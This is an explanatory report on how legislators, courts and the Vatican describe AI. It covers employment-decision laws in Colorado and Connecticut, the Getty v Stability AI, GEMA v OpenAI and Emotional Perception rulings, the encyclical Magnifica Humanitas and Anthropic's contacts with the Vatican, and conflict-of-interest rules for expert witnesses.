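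A company can influence a bill without influencing the law that is eventually passed. Pluribus News reported that Workday withdrew its endorsement of Bauer-Kahan's bill after amendments and offered to support it only with further changes. Connecticut passed a law on automated employment decisions in May 2026, but it applies to tools that are a "substantial factor" in those decisions, according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*. In April 2026, the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, still listed the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation in its *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*.

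### Colorado's wording

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also used the term "substantial factor". It would have required companies to assess and manage the risks of systems that made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in them. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

Colorado's new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Particle News' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules With Decision-Focused Framework* summarises this as any factor that is more than trivial and ranks, scores, recommends or otherwise affects the decision. This is a lower threshold than New York City's or Workday's. The table below applies each test to the employer that gives 40% of the weight to its software and 40% to its interviews.

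| Test | Covers the software? |
|---|---|
| New York City's law alone: "substantially assist" | Probably |
| New York City's final rule: more weight than any other factor | No |
| Workday's model: built, sold or modified to be "the controlling factor" | Almost certainly not |
| Colorado 2024 and Connecticut 2026: "substantial factor" | Probably |
| Colorado 2026: "materially influences" | Almost certainly |

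Colorado's threshold is low, but its duties are lighter than under the 2024 Act. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the replacement drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. The new law also limits developers' liability to the uses they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. Alston & Bird, another law firm, describes what remains as a system of notices and disclosures. A developer might prefer the new law even though its definition may cover more of the developer's products.

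The state attorney general must still write rules under the new law, and those rules could narrow "materially influences" as New York's department narrowed "substantially assist". The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by x.AI, the developer of the Grok models, could delay it.

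## What courts have been told an AI model is

Judges mostly have to work with the technical accounts the two sides give them, whereas legislators and regulators can choose whose advice to take. But each side in a case has an incentive to challenge the other's account. Judges also publish their reasons, so outsiders can often see which description of an AI model a court adopted and who supplied it.

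In three recent cases, the outcome depended on a description of what an AI model is. The courts had to decide whether a model fitted an older legal term: "infringing copy" in Getty Images v Stability AI, "reproduction" in GEMA v OpenAI, and "program for a computer" in Emotional Perception AI. None of them had to define AI in general.

### How a technical account enters a judgment

If both sides agree on a technical statement, a judge will normally accept it without testing it. The same usually happens when one side does not challenge the other's expert evidence. If the sides disagree, they may call expert witnesses (who owe duties to the court), run experiments or submit published research, and the judge decides which account is more convincing. Only the judge decides what the words of a statute mean.

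Statements that both sides agree on are the least tested part of a judgment, so a mistaken one can go uncorrected if neither side has a reason to dispute it.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the developer Stability AI in England over Stable Diffusion, a family of models that generate images from text. Getty alleged that Stability had trained the models on millions of Getty's photographs without permission. Stability accepted that it had used at least some of them.

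Shortly before closing submissions, Getty dropped most of its copyright case. It had no evidence that Stable Diffusion was trained in the UK, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the allegedly infringing images. One copyright claim remained. UK law forbids a business to import an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this was true of the model's weights.

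In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court explained that Stability AI's trained network makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, guided by the user's prompt. It needs no training data to do this, and "the model itself does not store training data".

That last statement decided much of the case, and nobody disputed it. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion was a copy of its photographs or contained copies of them. Stability also agreed not to contest that 17 sample works had been used to train several versions, and Getty did not challenge the evidence of Stability's expert about where the first version's architecture came from. Both sides' experiments tested how often the model produced imitation Getty watermarks, which mattered for a separate trade mark claim.

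The judge rejected the remaining copyright claim. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" and called Getty's central argument "entirely misconceived" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

The judge decided several legal points herself, some of them against Stability. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* notes that she accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a set of weights can be one. According to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she also found that offering the weights for download in the UK amounted to importing them. Had the model been an infringing copy, Stability would have had reason to know it, partly because its staff had discussed the watermarks. Stability therefore won this claim mainly because the weights did not contain copies of the images.

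### How a model memorises text

The Munich case was about language models, which can repeat passages from their training data. Researchers call this memorisation, and CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* calls the output of memorised text "regurgitation".

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score / T) / sum of e^(score / T) for all tokens.

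T is a setting called temperature. When it is close to zero, the software almost always picks the token with the highest score. A higher temperature makes the other tokens more likely to be picked. The software adds the chosen token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the training text get higher scores. A sentence that appears once usually has little effect, but the words of a hit song may appear on hundreds of websites, and each copy raises their scores further.

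"36 Grad", one of the songs in the Munich case, has a 25-word chorus. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word is one token, the correct next word always scores 5, and the only alternative scores 1.

| Temperature | Chance of each correct word | Chance of the whole chorus |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 64% |
| 2 | 88% | 4% |

The weights are the same in every row. A model that has learned a chorus well can therefore still get it wrong, because the software makes a random choice after the model calculates its scores.

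The same arithmetic makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for a long match. If a model had not been trained on the chorus and had a 20% chance of producing each correct word, its chance of producing all 25 would be 0.2^25, or about 3 in a billion billion. Researchers can also look for memorisation without the training data, by measuring the probabilities a model assigns to a text. One such measure, perplexity, is roughly 1 divided by the typical probability of each token. In this example, it is about 1.02 for the memorised chorus at a temperature of 1 and 5 for the unfamiliar one.

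An engineer who opened the file of weights would find numbers and no lyrics, but those numbers make the chorus the most likely answer when someone asks for it. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the model "stores" the song.

### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. With web search turned off, its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were and how its first verse went. ChatGPT produced recognisable lyrics, in most cases mixed with invented lines.

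*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a judgment of the Munich regional court (LG München I), begins with a long technical description that neither side disputed, covering tokens, weights, temperature and how each word is chosen. The parties also agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, that models sometimes repeat such data, and that nobody had found a way to prevent this completely.

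GEMA described a trained model as a fixed mathematical function that always gives the same probabilities for the same input. It argued that separate "decoding" software chose the words at random, so the errors came from that software and the complete lyrics were in the model. It accused OpenAI of failing to distinguish the model from the decoding software and from the system as a whole.

OpenAI replied that its technology had no separate decoding step after the model. It said the model did not store or copy particular training data, and that no identifiable set of data in the model embodied any song. It said the parameters reflected relationships and patterns among words learned from the whole dataset, and that probabilities arose only when a user entered a prompt. OpenAI also argued that GEMA had provoked the answers by testing prompts repeatedly and by setting up some custom chatbots as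 "experts" on lyrics.

The court agreed with GEMA that the lyrics were in the model. It relied on a comparison of the outputs with the lyrics and on research papers that GEMA had submitted, including Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files are in the Computer*. It did not cite an expert's report. The court reasoned that the prompts were too simple to have supplied the words and that the lyrics were too long and complex to appear by chance.

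OpenAI tried to show that a user can force an output, but the attempt probably hurt its case overall. It gave ChatGPT a riddle with 13 parts, including the product of 6 and 6 and the surname of a German goalkeeper. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court accepted that such a prompt provokes an output, but thought the contrast with GEMA's plain questions made GEMA's case more plausible.

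The court then had to decide whether memorisation was a "reproduction". EU copyright law covers reproduction "in any manner or form", and German courts require a physical fixation that lets people perceive the work directly or indirectly. An MP3 file qualifies even though it discards part of the recording and needs a player. The court also compared the model to a type of JPEG image file in which the information is scattered. It therefore considered it enough that a user with a screen and a simple prompt could make the lyrics appear, whether or not each song had a separate block of data.

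These comparisons are reasonable but imperfect. An MP3 player produces the same song every time, while a chatbot may invent much of it. The court also said that the model had taken over the lyrics completely, which goes further than some of the evidence. In the output for "Männer", for example, it identified only the first four lines (15 words) as a word-for-word match, and the output also contained invented text. GEMA's theory about decoding could explain the rest, but the court did not test it. The result did not depend on whether the model had taken over the complete lyrics, because copying a protected part of a work is also reproduction.

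OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. The court held that this covers copies made to prepare the training data, but not lyrics that remain in the model afterwards. OpenAI also denied fault. The court cited a 2021 study by Carlini and others, in which researchers extracted more than 600 word-for-word passages of training data from GPT-2. One of the researchers worked for OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI had helped to confirm the matches. The court concluded that the company had known about memorisation since 2021 and had been at least negligent.

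### Why the two courts reached different results

The English and Munich judgments came out a week apart and seem to contradict each other, but the courts had different evidence.

| | Getty Images v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Stable Diffusion | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| Did the model contain the works? | Getty did not claim that it did | Disputed; the court found that it did |
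| Outputs resembling the works | Getty dropped this claim | Central evidence |
| Link to the country | Users could download the weights in the UK | OpenAI ran the models on servers in Europe, including Germany |
| Legal question | Is the model an "infringing copy"? | Does the model contain a "reproduction"? |
| "Learned patterns" description | Adopted | Held not to decide the case |

The difference in evidence probably explains most of the difference in outcome. If GEMA had conceded that the models contained no lyrics, the Munich court could hardly have found a reproduction inside them, though it might still have held OpenAI liable for the outputs. If Getty had proved that a simple prompt, such as a photograph's title, brought up that photograph, the English judge could not have treated the absence of stored copies as common ground. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also attributes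 the result to the evidence that the weights had never contained or stored copies.

Getty had a reason to base its argument on how Stability made the model's weights. That argument could have covered every photograph used in training, while a claim that the model contained Getty's photographs would have needed proof for individual works. But the argument required the court to treat a model as an infringing copy even if it contained no copy, and the judge refused.

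The rest of the difference between the judgments comes from the law each court applied. The Munich court applied a very broad EU rule, under which it is enough that the lyrics can be reproduced from the model. The English judge interpreted a narrower phrase in a UK statute, and asked whether the weights stored a copy or had ever contained one. She did not have to decide whether a text that exists only as a pattern of probabilities is "stored". An English court that did have to decide might agree with Munich, since it would already accept that an article can be intangible, or it might require something closer to a file.

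Developers usually describe a model as learned patterns rather than stored works. A London court accepted that description and a Munich court rejected it. The London judge used almost the same words a developer would, but she relied on Getty's concession and the evidence in that case. She did not choose between rival theories of what a model contains.

The Munich court (LG München I) held that it made no difference whether the model was described as storing data or, as OpenAI put it, reflecting patterns. It left open how memorisation works in detail. OpenAI had argued that statistical information from training merely enabled the model to generate statistically likely sequences of tokens. The court held, in nearly the same words, that this was enough for a reproduction if the sequences recognisably repeated the lyrics. OpenAI's influence on the ruling's wording is unusually clear, though the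 court reached the opposite conclusion from the one OpenAI wanted.

### Emotional Perception AI

In the patent case, the developer, Emotional Perception AI, applied for a UK patent on a system that recommends media files such as music. According to Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability in Emotional Perception* (2026), the system's neural network learns to connect measurable properties of a file, such as tempo, with people's emotional responses to it. UK law does not allow patents on "a program for a computer" as such, so the company had a reason to argue that its network was not a program.

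A patent applicant has to describe the invention, so the technical account started with the developer. The UK Supreme Court's official press summary of *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) gives a standard account of how training adjusts a neural network. The dispute was mainly about what to call such a network rather than how it operates, and three courts each gave a different answer.

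| Court | Is the network a program? | Does the ban on patenting programs apply? |
|---|---|---|
| High Court, November 2023 | No | No |
| Court of Appeal, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Supreme Court, February 2026 | Yes | No, because the invention needs hardware |

Mondaq's *Emotional Perception* reports that many people criticised the 2023 judgment, partly for its narrow idea of a program. The Court of Appeal held that the weights and biases, which are both learned numbers, are themselves a computer program.

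The Supreme Court agreed that the network is a program. IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026) summarises the court's definition of a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to produce desired manipulations of data. The computer does not need a central processing unit. The court thought it unreasonable to tie the European Patent Convention, the treaty behind the UK rule, to the technology common at the time.

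Under the Supreme Court's definition, it matters little that nobody writes a network's weights or that they are numbers, not instructions, as an engineer might object, because they still determine what the machine does with its data. How far the word "program" should extend is a legal choice that no expert could have made for the court.

Emotional Perception lost the argument about the definition but won its appeal. The court dropped the test that UK courts had used since 2006 and adopted the European Patent Office's approach. As JUVE Patent's *Emotional Perception and 8 New Square reopen AI case at Supreme Court* explains, a program is no longer excluded from patenting if it needs physical hardware, however ordinary. Almost any useful network needs such hardware. The new test helped developers more than a favourable definition of "program" would have. The invention must still be new and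 inventive, and only features that make a technical contribution count towards that, so the company may still fail to get a patent.

### Appeals in late 2026

Both copyright judgments are under appeal. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and has most likely not ruled yet. The court cannot decide in this appeal whether training a model in the UK infringes copyright, because Getty dropped that claim at trial.

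OpenAI's case is probably still pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed it as pending in mid-2026.

The EU's Court of Justice may decide some of the same questions first, in a case a Hungarian court referred to it in 2025. GEMA had asked the Munich court to refer its own questions, partly because it thought the Hungarian court had described the technology imprecisely. The Munich court refused because it had no doubts about the law. GEMA's concern was serious because the Court of Justice interprets EU law using the facts the national court supplies, so a poor description from one country could affect the law across the EU.

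Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright. The case is almost certainly the Hungarian one. The adviser's opinion does not bind the court, and a ruling about the chatbot's answers might not settle whether the model itself contains a copy.

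### What a court's definition binds

A court's findings of fact apply only to the parties and products before it. The English judge's statement that the model stores no training data applies to Stable Diffusion and is based on the evidence in that trial. She warned that she could decide only the "diminished" case that was left. The Munich ruling covers nine lyrics in two models and does not establish that those models memorised everything they were trained on.

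Rulings on the law apply more widely, depending on the court. Lower courts in the UK must follow the Supreme Court's reading of "program" in patent cases. The High Court's reading of "infringing copy" is persuasive, but the Court of Appeal can replace it. The Munich judgment does not bind other German courts, and neither copyright ruling binds a court abroad.

Other courts can still borrow a definition that does not bind them. *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), from SUISA, a Swiss society that collects royalties for musicians, calls the Munich judgment a good indication of how European courts might approach AI and music, though it has no direct effect in Switzerland. Borrowing a legal argument this way is normal, but borrowing a finding of fact is riskier because a summary can easily leave out the concession behind it. Latham & Watkins condense part of the Getty judgment to say there are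 no "copies in the model". A developer could quote that line in another country as if an English court had investigated the question and settled it for AI models in general.

The legal terms are also hard to transfer from one case to another. The same weights could be the product of learned patterns, a computer program and a copy of a song, because courts decide different questions about them under copyright and patent law. A judge who borrows one of these descriptions has to check which question it was meant to answer and whether anyone in the original case had a reason to dispute it.

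## The Vatican's account of AI in the encyclical Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), published on 25 May 2026, contains a short account of what AI is. Popes don't have to explain where such an account came from, though judges usually do. Part of Leo's account closely resembles how people at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been describing their work. Another part conflicts, or nearly conflicts, with what an Anthropic co-founder said at the encyclical's launch.

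An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching. The University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame experts respond to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical Magnifica humanitas* describes this one as moral guidance to bishops, clergy and the faithful. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative documents a pope issues, and the Church has about 1.4 billion members, but this one imposes no legal duties on companies. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the Industrial Revolution. It has more than 42,000 words, many of them about work, war and earlier Church teaching, and its account of AI takes up paragraphs 97 to 99.

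### Contacts between the Vatican and developers

Vatican officials had been talking to technology companies for about ten years before the encyclical. Many of these conversations took place in the Minerva Dialogues, which Anna Rowlands, a theologian at Durham University, describes as closed-door conferences with leading figures from the Church and the industry. The National Catholic Reporter (2026) lists IBM, Microsoft and Google among the companies involved, and Fortune (2026) reports that Cisco executives also met Vatican representatives privately.

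In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, produced the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Signatories pledge to follow principles such as transparency and responsibility. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco have signed, but Anthropic has not.

Anthropic's best-documented contacts with religious leaders came later, and in those the company asked for advice. In late March 2026, about 15 Christian thinkers met its staff in San Francisco. Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads research into what happens inside models, helped organise the meeting. Staff explained how they build and train Claude and asked for views on its ethics.

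According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Anthropic wanted help refining Claude's "constitution", the written principles the company uses in training. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and other participants. Greg Cootsona, who heads the organisation AI and Faith, recalls staff saying the questions had become too big for them.

Bishop Paul Tighe, secretary of the Dicastery (department) for Culture and Education, connects these conversations to the Vatican's own writing on AI. He co-wrote the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, and contributed to Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave. He probably heard how the company talks about its models, but there is no public sign that he worked on the encyclical's description of AI.

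### Antiqua et nova

The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et nova* in January 2025, under Pope Francis. It begins with the computer scientist John McCarthy's 1950s description of AI as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. It explains that recent systems rely more on statistical inference from large datasets than on logical deduction.

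The departments mainly objected to using "intelligence" in the same sense for people and machines. They argued that AI researchers judge a machine's intelligence by whether it completes its task. In the Catholic tradition, human intelligence also involves a body, relationships with others and a search for truth. They concluded that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, and that it is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

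The OECD definition also takes this functional approach, since it depends on what a system does with its input. The Vatican disputed the inference that a machine with the right outputs must have a mind like ours, but it did not dispute that such a definition correctly identifies which machines count as AI.

Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit priest, argues in an essay on the encyclical that the biggest changes since *Antiqua et nova* are in scope and authority. Vatican departments issued that 2025 note, whereas an encyclical comes from the pope and becomes part of the Church's social teaching.

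### Paragraphs 97 to 99

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTMH* (2026), an online commentary on the whole encyclical, Leo turns to AI in paragraph 97 and limits himself to the technical detail he needs.

In paragraph 98, Leo warns that anything written about AI may soon be out of date, and that everyone, "including those who design them", has only a limited understanding of how these systems work. He explains this limited understanding by saying that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built". Developers create a framework within which the intelligence "grows", rather than designing every detail directly.

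This is a fair description of how developers make a model, since nobody sets its weights by hand. An engineer can look up any weight but usually cannot say what it contributes to an answer. Leo's term is "AI system", and the description fits a system less well because people design the software around the model.

Leo also writes that the internal representations and processes of these systems remain "unknown". That is slightly too strong. Researchers, including Olah's team, have traced how models carry out some tasks, such as adding two numbers or choosing a rhyme in advance, though they can explain only a small part of what a large model does.

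In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo says that no single, comprehensive definition of AI is possible. The lack of one causes few problems for the encyclical, because no regulator will have to decide whether it applies to a particular system, such as a bank's credit scoring system.

Leo then describes AI largely by what it lacks. He grants that it often surpasses people in speed and computing capacity, but says it merely imitates certain functions of human intelligence and remains "entirely tied to data processing". In his account, AI systems have no experiences, bodies, joy, pain or moral conscience, and they cannot bear responsibility for consequences. They "do not understand what they produce" because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. They learn through "statistical adaptation", without "inner growth".

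The last phrase limits the growth metaphor in the previous paragraph. A model may grow in that its structure develops without a detailed plan, but in Leo's view it does not mature as a person does, through choices, mistakes and forgiveness.

The two paragraphs are harder to reconcile on whether AI systems feel or understand anything. If nobody knows how these systems work inside, it is unclear how Leo can be sure that they don't. Some of his claims, such as his denial that chatbots have bodies, don't depend on that knowledge. His claim about understanding also depends partly on how he defines the word. A chatbot that explained a proof perfectly would still not understand it in Leo's sense, because it would lack the spiritual perspective he requires.

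The claim that AI does not feel joy or pain is more open to challenge, since evidence about a model's internal processes might bear on it. Mowshowitz complains that Leo asserts much of paragraph 99 without evidence. A Catholic could answer that the claim rests on a view of the human person that the Church held long before computers existed. That answer explains Leo's confidence but won't persuade anyone who doesn't share the view.

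### Olah's speech

At the launch in the Vatican, Olah said that engineers understand an airplane because they designed every part of it, whereas AI models are "grown" from an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech (Anthropic, 2026). He compared this to bringing a fictional character to life.

| Subject | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Olah's speech |
|---|---|---|
| How AI comes about | "cultivated" more than "built" | "grown" |
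| What developers provide | a framework within which the intelligence "grows" | a structure "roughly modeled after the brain" |
| How well people understand it | designers have only a limited understanding | "mysterious even to those of us who train them" |
| Emotions | AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" | internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear, grief and others |
| Awareness | AI systems have no experiences | "evidence of introspection" |
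| What people should do | scientific research and "moral and spiritual discernment" | "ongoing discernment" about the nature of models |

The phrase "functionally mirror" describes a similarity in function and leaves open whether a network feels anything. Suppose a network had a pattern of activity that appeared whenever a user described a danger and that made cautious answers more likely. The pattern would do some of what fear does in a person, whether or not the network felt afraid. Olah told the audience that he did not know what his team's findings meant.

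He did not describe the evidence of introspection, but he may have had in mind an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2025. Researchers recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produced in a Claude model, inserted that pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that some models can report on parts of their own processing, though unreliably, but it does not show that they have experiences.

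People disagreed about whether Olah had contradicted the pope. National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026) calls the nature of AI a major point of tension between them, and notes that everyone at a Vatican event normally agrees. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Olah had flatly contradicted paragraph 99. Mowshowitz saw no necessary contradiction, because a state can function like grief without anyone feeling grief.

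Mowshowitz is right about the logic, but the two accounts differ in substance. Leo treats the question as settled and warns against confusing AI with human intelligence, while Olah presented it as open and asked the Church to keep thinking about it.

### Where the growing metaphor came from

Olah had been using the metaphor for at least 18 months. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he said that people grow neural networks instead of programming them. He compared the architecture to a scaffold and the goal of training to a light that the network grows towards.

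Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", an idea he credited to Olah. He compared training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. Developers set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares then used the metaphor in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September, which has a chapter titled "Grown, Not Crafted". They argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone and that the world should stop companies from building it. One online commenter on the encyclical thought Leo had taken the metaphor from this book.

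The book is a possible source, but the wording is closer to Anthropic's. Leo and Amodei both contrast growing with building, while the book's chapter title contrasts growing with crafting. Leo's "framework" also resembles Olah's scaffold. Leo does not discuss the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, which is central to the book's main argument.

Translation makes such small differences less reliable as evidence. One Vatican official told reporters that the encyclical had "no original" version, and the National Catholic Register notes that people of many nationalities typically contribute to such documents. The usual Italian verb for growing a crop is *coltivare*, so "grown" may have become "cultivated" through translation into Italian and back into English. "Crafted" could have become "built" in the same way.

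By 2026 the metaphor of AI as something grown was also common in writing about the field, so someone working on the encyclical could have picked it up from a lecture or a newspaper. *Antiqua et nova* had explained AI through the field's history and statistical methods, so the metaphor appears to have been new to Vatican teaching. It most likely goes back to Anthropic indirectly, because Olah and Amodei did so much to popularise it, but this does not mean anyone at Anthropic gave it to the Vatican.

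Leo had signed the encyclical ten days before Olah's speech, so the speech, at least, cannot have been the source. When Olah said that models remain mysterious, "as the Holy Father observes", he was citing the pope's agreement with something Anthropic had been saying for years.

### Who advised on the draft

No first-hand account of who advised on the draft appears to be public. America Magazine's *Pope Leo will publish first encyclical 'Magnifica Humanitas' on preserving humanity* (2026) notes that the doctrine department always has an important say in encyclicals. The department's head, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, helped present *Magnifica Humanitas*.

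Leo acknowledged at the launch that the Church does "not possess technical answers", so someone with technical knowledge probably informed paragraph 98. That person need not have worked for an AI developer. The National Catholic Reporter (2026) describes Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who teaches theology in Rome, as a key reference point for the Vatican on AI. He could have explained how developers train a neural network, and so could many computer scientists at Catholic universities.

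The Vatican kept the text unusually secret. Many bishops received only brief summaries before the release, and journalists had five and a half hours to read the whole document. Outsiders therefore have no series of drafts to compare, unlike with the EU AI Act.

Two of the four kinds of evidence of influence are present here, access and a matching metaphor. There is good evidence of access for developers in general and some for Anthropic in particular. But Anthropic is not known to have requested any wording, and there is no way to tell whether paragraph 98 would have read differently without the company's contacts.

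### Whether the metaphor favours developers

The metaphor could help a developer avoid blame. When a bridge collapses, investigators look for the engineer who designed the part that failed. If a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, its developer could say that nobody designed the behaviour and it emerged in training. The excuse would sound more convincing if the pope had described AI in the same way.

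Saying that an AI model was grown rather than designed would be a weak excuse for the harm it causes. A company that grows and sells mushrooms is responsible for poisonous ones even though it did not design them. The Munich court found OpenAI at least negligent over song lyrics contained in its model's weights, although nobody at the company had chosen to put them there. A developer that knows it can't predict how its product will behave has more reason to test it before release.

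Developers also have more control than the metaphor suggests. They choose the model's training data, decide which answers to reward and can retrain the model if they dislike the result. Anthropic writes down the character it wants Claude to have, and Olah himself spoke of "what character we choose". He was arguing that people outside computer science should help make that choice, so he was assuming that the company can choose.

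In Leo's account, people must bear responsibility because AI cannot, so he does not use the metaphor to excuse anyone. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Leo holds the makers of predatory technology morally responsible and wants a specific person to answer for every potentially lethal decision. He also calls for governments to regulate AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use the same metaphor, want far stricter rules than any developer has asked for.

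It therefore seems more likely from the text that the Church accepted an accurate description of how developers make models but rejected Olah's view of what those models might be. Paragraph 99 follows *Antiqua et nova* closely, although the Vatican had been in contact with the industry for another 16 months. If Anthropic had shaped the whole account, at least some of Olah's uncertainty about emotions would probably appear there.

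This conclusion has two limits. A company that wants customers to see chatbots as ordinary tools would be happy with paragraph 99, so Leo's rejection of Olah's view is not a defeat for developers in general. A developer could also benefit from paragraph 98 without having influenced its wording. For example, a lawyer defending a company could quote the sentence about cultivation and leave out everything Leo says about responsibility.

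The encyclical also goes further than Anthropic on weapons. Leo writes that nobody may entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use Claude in autonomous weapons. But Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who praised the refusal, told the National Catholic Reporter that the company objects only because today's technology is unreliable. Anthropic has not ruled out such weapons permanently.

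### The dispute over Olah's presence

Olah gave the audience a reason to be cautious about his own account. He said every leading AI laboratory, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, including commercial pressure, the wish to stay at the forefront of research, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He said that however sincere the people in these companies are, "we will always be influenced by those incentives". He asked for informed outside critics who would tell the laboratories when they were failing.

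Olah's admission was unusually frank for a company founder, and it applies to everything else he said. Some estimates valued Anthropic at about $900 billion, and press reports describe him as a billionaire. A claim that a company's models have something like emotions may be sincere and still make its product seem more remarkable. It may also create trouble for the company, because people could ask what it owes the models. The admission doesn't show whether his claims about models are right, so other researchers need to be able to test them.

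The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that before the launch, critics had accused the Vatican of tacitly endorsing Anthropic. The company stood to gain from an endorsement because it was in a legal fight with the Trump administration over military use of its technology. Futurism's *Eating and Having Cake* criticizes Anthropic for building AI that it calls potentially dangerous while sending people to the Vatican to ask for more oversight.

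Rowlands, who sat on the panel with Olah, writes that some people welcomed his presence as serious engagement, while others saw naivety about "corporate capture" or a preference for "the voices of capital". She adds that the Vatican does not think the technology sector is neutral and does not claim to be neutral itself. This argument for openness would be stronger if the Vatican had also publicly named the people who advised on the text.

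Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that it may make little sense to ask whether such companies mean what they say. She would look instead at what they do and what their business model encourages. This is a better test than sincerity, because Olah himself had said that good intentions don't remove the pressure.

The reason for the invitation is also uncertain. A second article in Fortune (2026) presents it as part of the Vatican's long effort to talk to Silicon Valley about AI's harms to people, while the National Catholic Reporter wrote before the launch that the reason was unclear. Ricky Manalo, a priest who has taken part in meetings between the Church and AI companies, warned against reading the invitation as an endorsement. He thought it might show interest in Olah's speciality, the study of how models reach their outputs. That would fit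 paragraph 98, which calls for this kind of research.

Two of the people who defended the Church's contact with Anthropic had worked with the company. Green said that, of everyone in the industry, Olah was "probably the right person" to invite, and Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley, said it would be "morally reprehensible" not to work with technology leaders who had asked for partnership. Both had contributed to Claude's constitution, and Green had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government. They are well informed about the company as a result, but they also have a stake in the view that working with it is worthwhile.

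## Conflict-of-interest rules for expert witnesses and for other advisers

Outsiders do not know who explained AI to the people who drafted *Magnifica Humanitas*. In a lawsuit, the judge and both sides would have known the expert's name and could have asked who was paying. Courts have long distrusted paid experts. Sir George Jessel, an English judge, complained in the 1870s that many experts considered themselves "the paid agents of the person who employs them". Justice Cromwell quoted the remark in the Supreme Court of Canada's *WBLI c. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015), known to lawyers as *White Burgess*.

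Despite this distrust, English, Canadian and American courts usually let an expert with a conflict of interest give evidence. They rely on disclosure and on the opposing party, which has a strong incentive to attack a weak opinion. Institutions that define AI often take advice from people with the same conflicts, but they seldom have an opposing party to challenge that advice.

### An engineer gives her opinion

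Suppose a developer sells software that uses logistic regression to rank job applicants. Its contract with a customer promises that the software is not an "AI system" and copies the OECD's definition of the term. The customer sues for breach of contract, and the developer asks one of its own engineers to give evidence. She helped build the software, earns a salary from the developer and owns shares in it. In her opinion, the software is not an AI system.

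The engineer's evidence would mix fact, technical opinion and law. Any witness may describe what she saw and did, such as how her team built the software. Only an expert may give an opinion on whether fitting a formula to past hires works the same way as training a larger model. The judge, not the engineer, normally decides whether the software fits the words of the contract.

### England

The engineer would need the court's permission to give expert evidence. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the section of England's Civil Procedure Rules on experts, her duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays her. Her report must give the substance of her instructions and end with a statement that she understands and has complied with this duty. Its supplement, *Practice Direction 35*, also requires her to summarise the range of opinion where experts differ.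 If she signs a false statement without honestly believing it, she could face proceedings for contempt of court.

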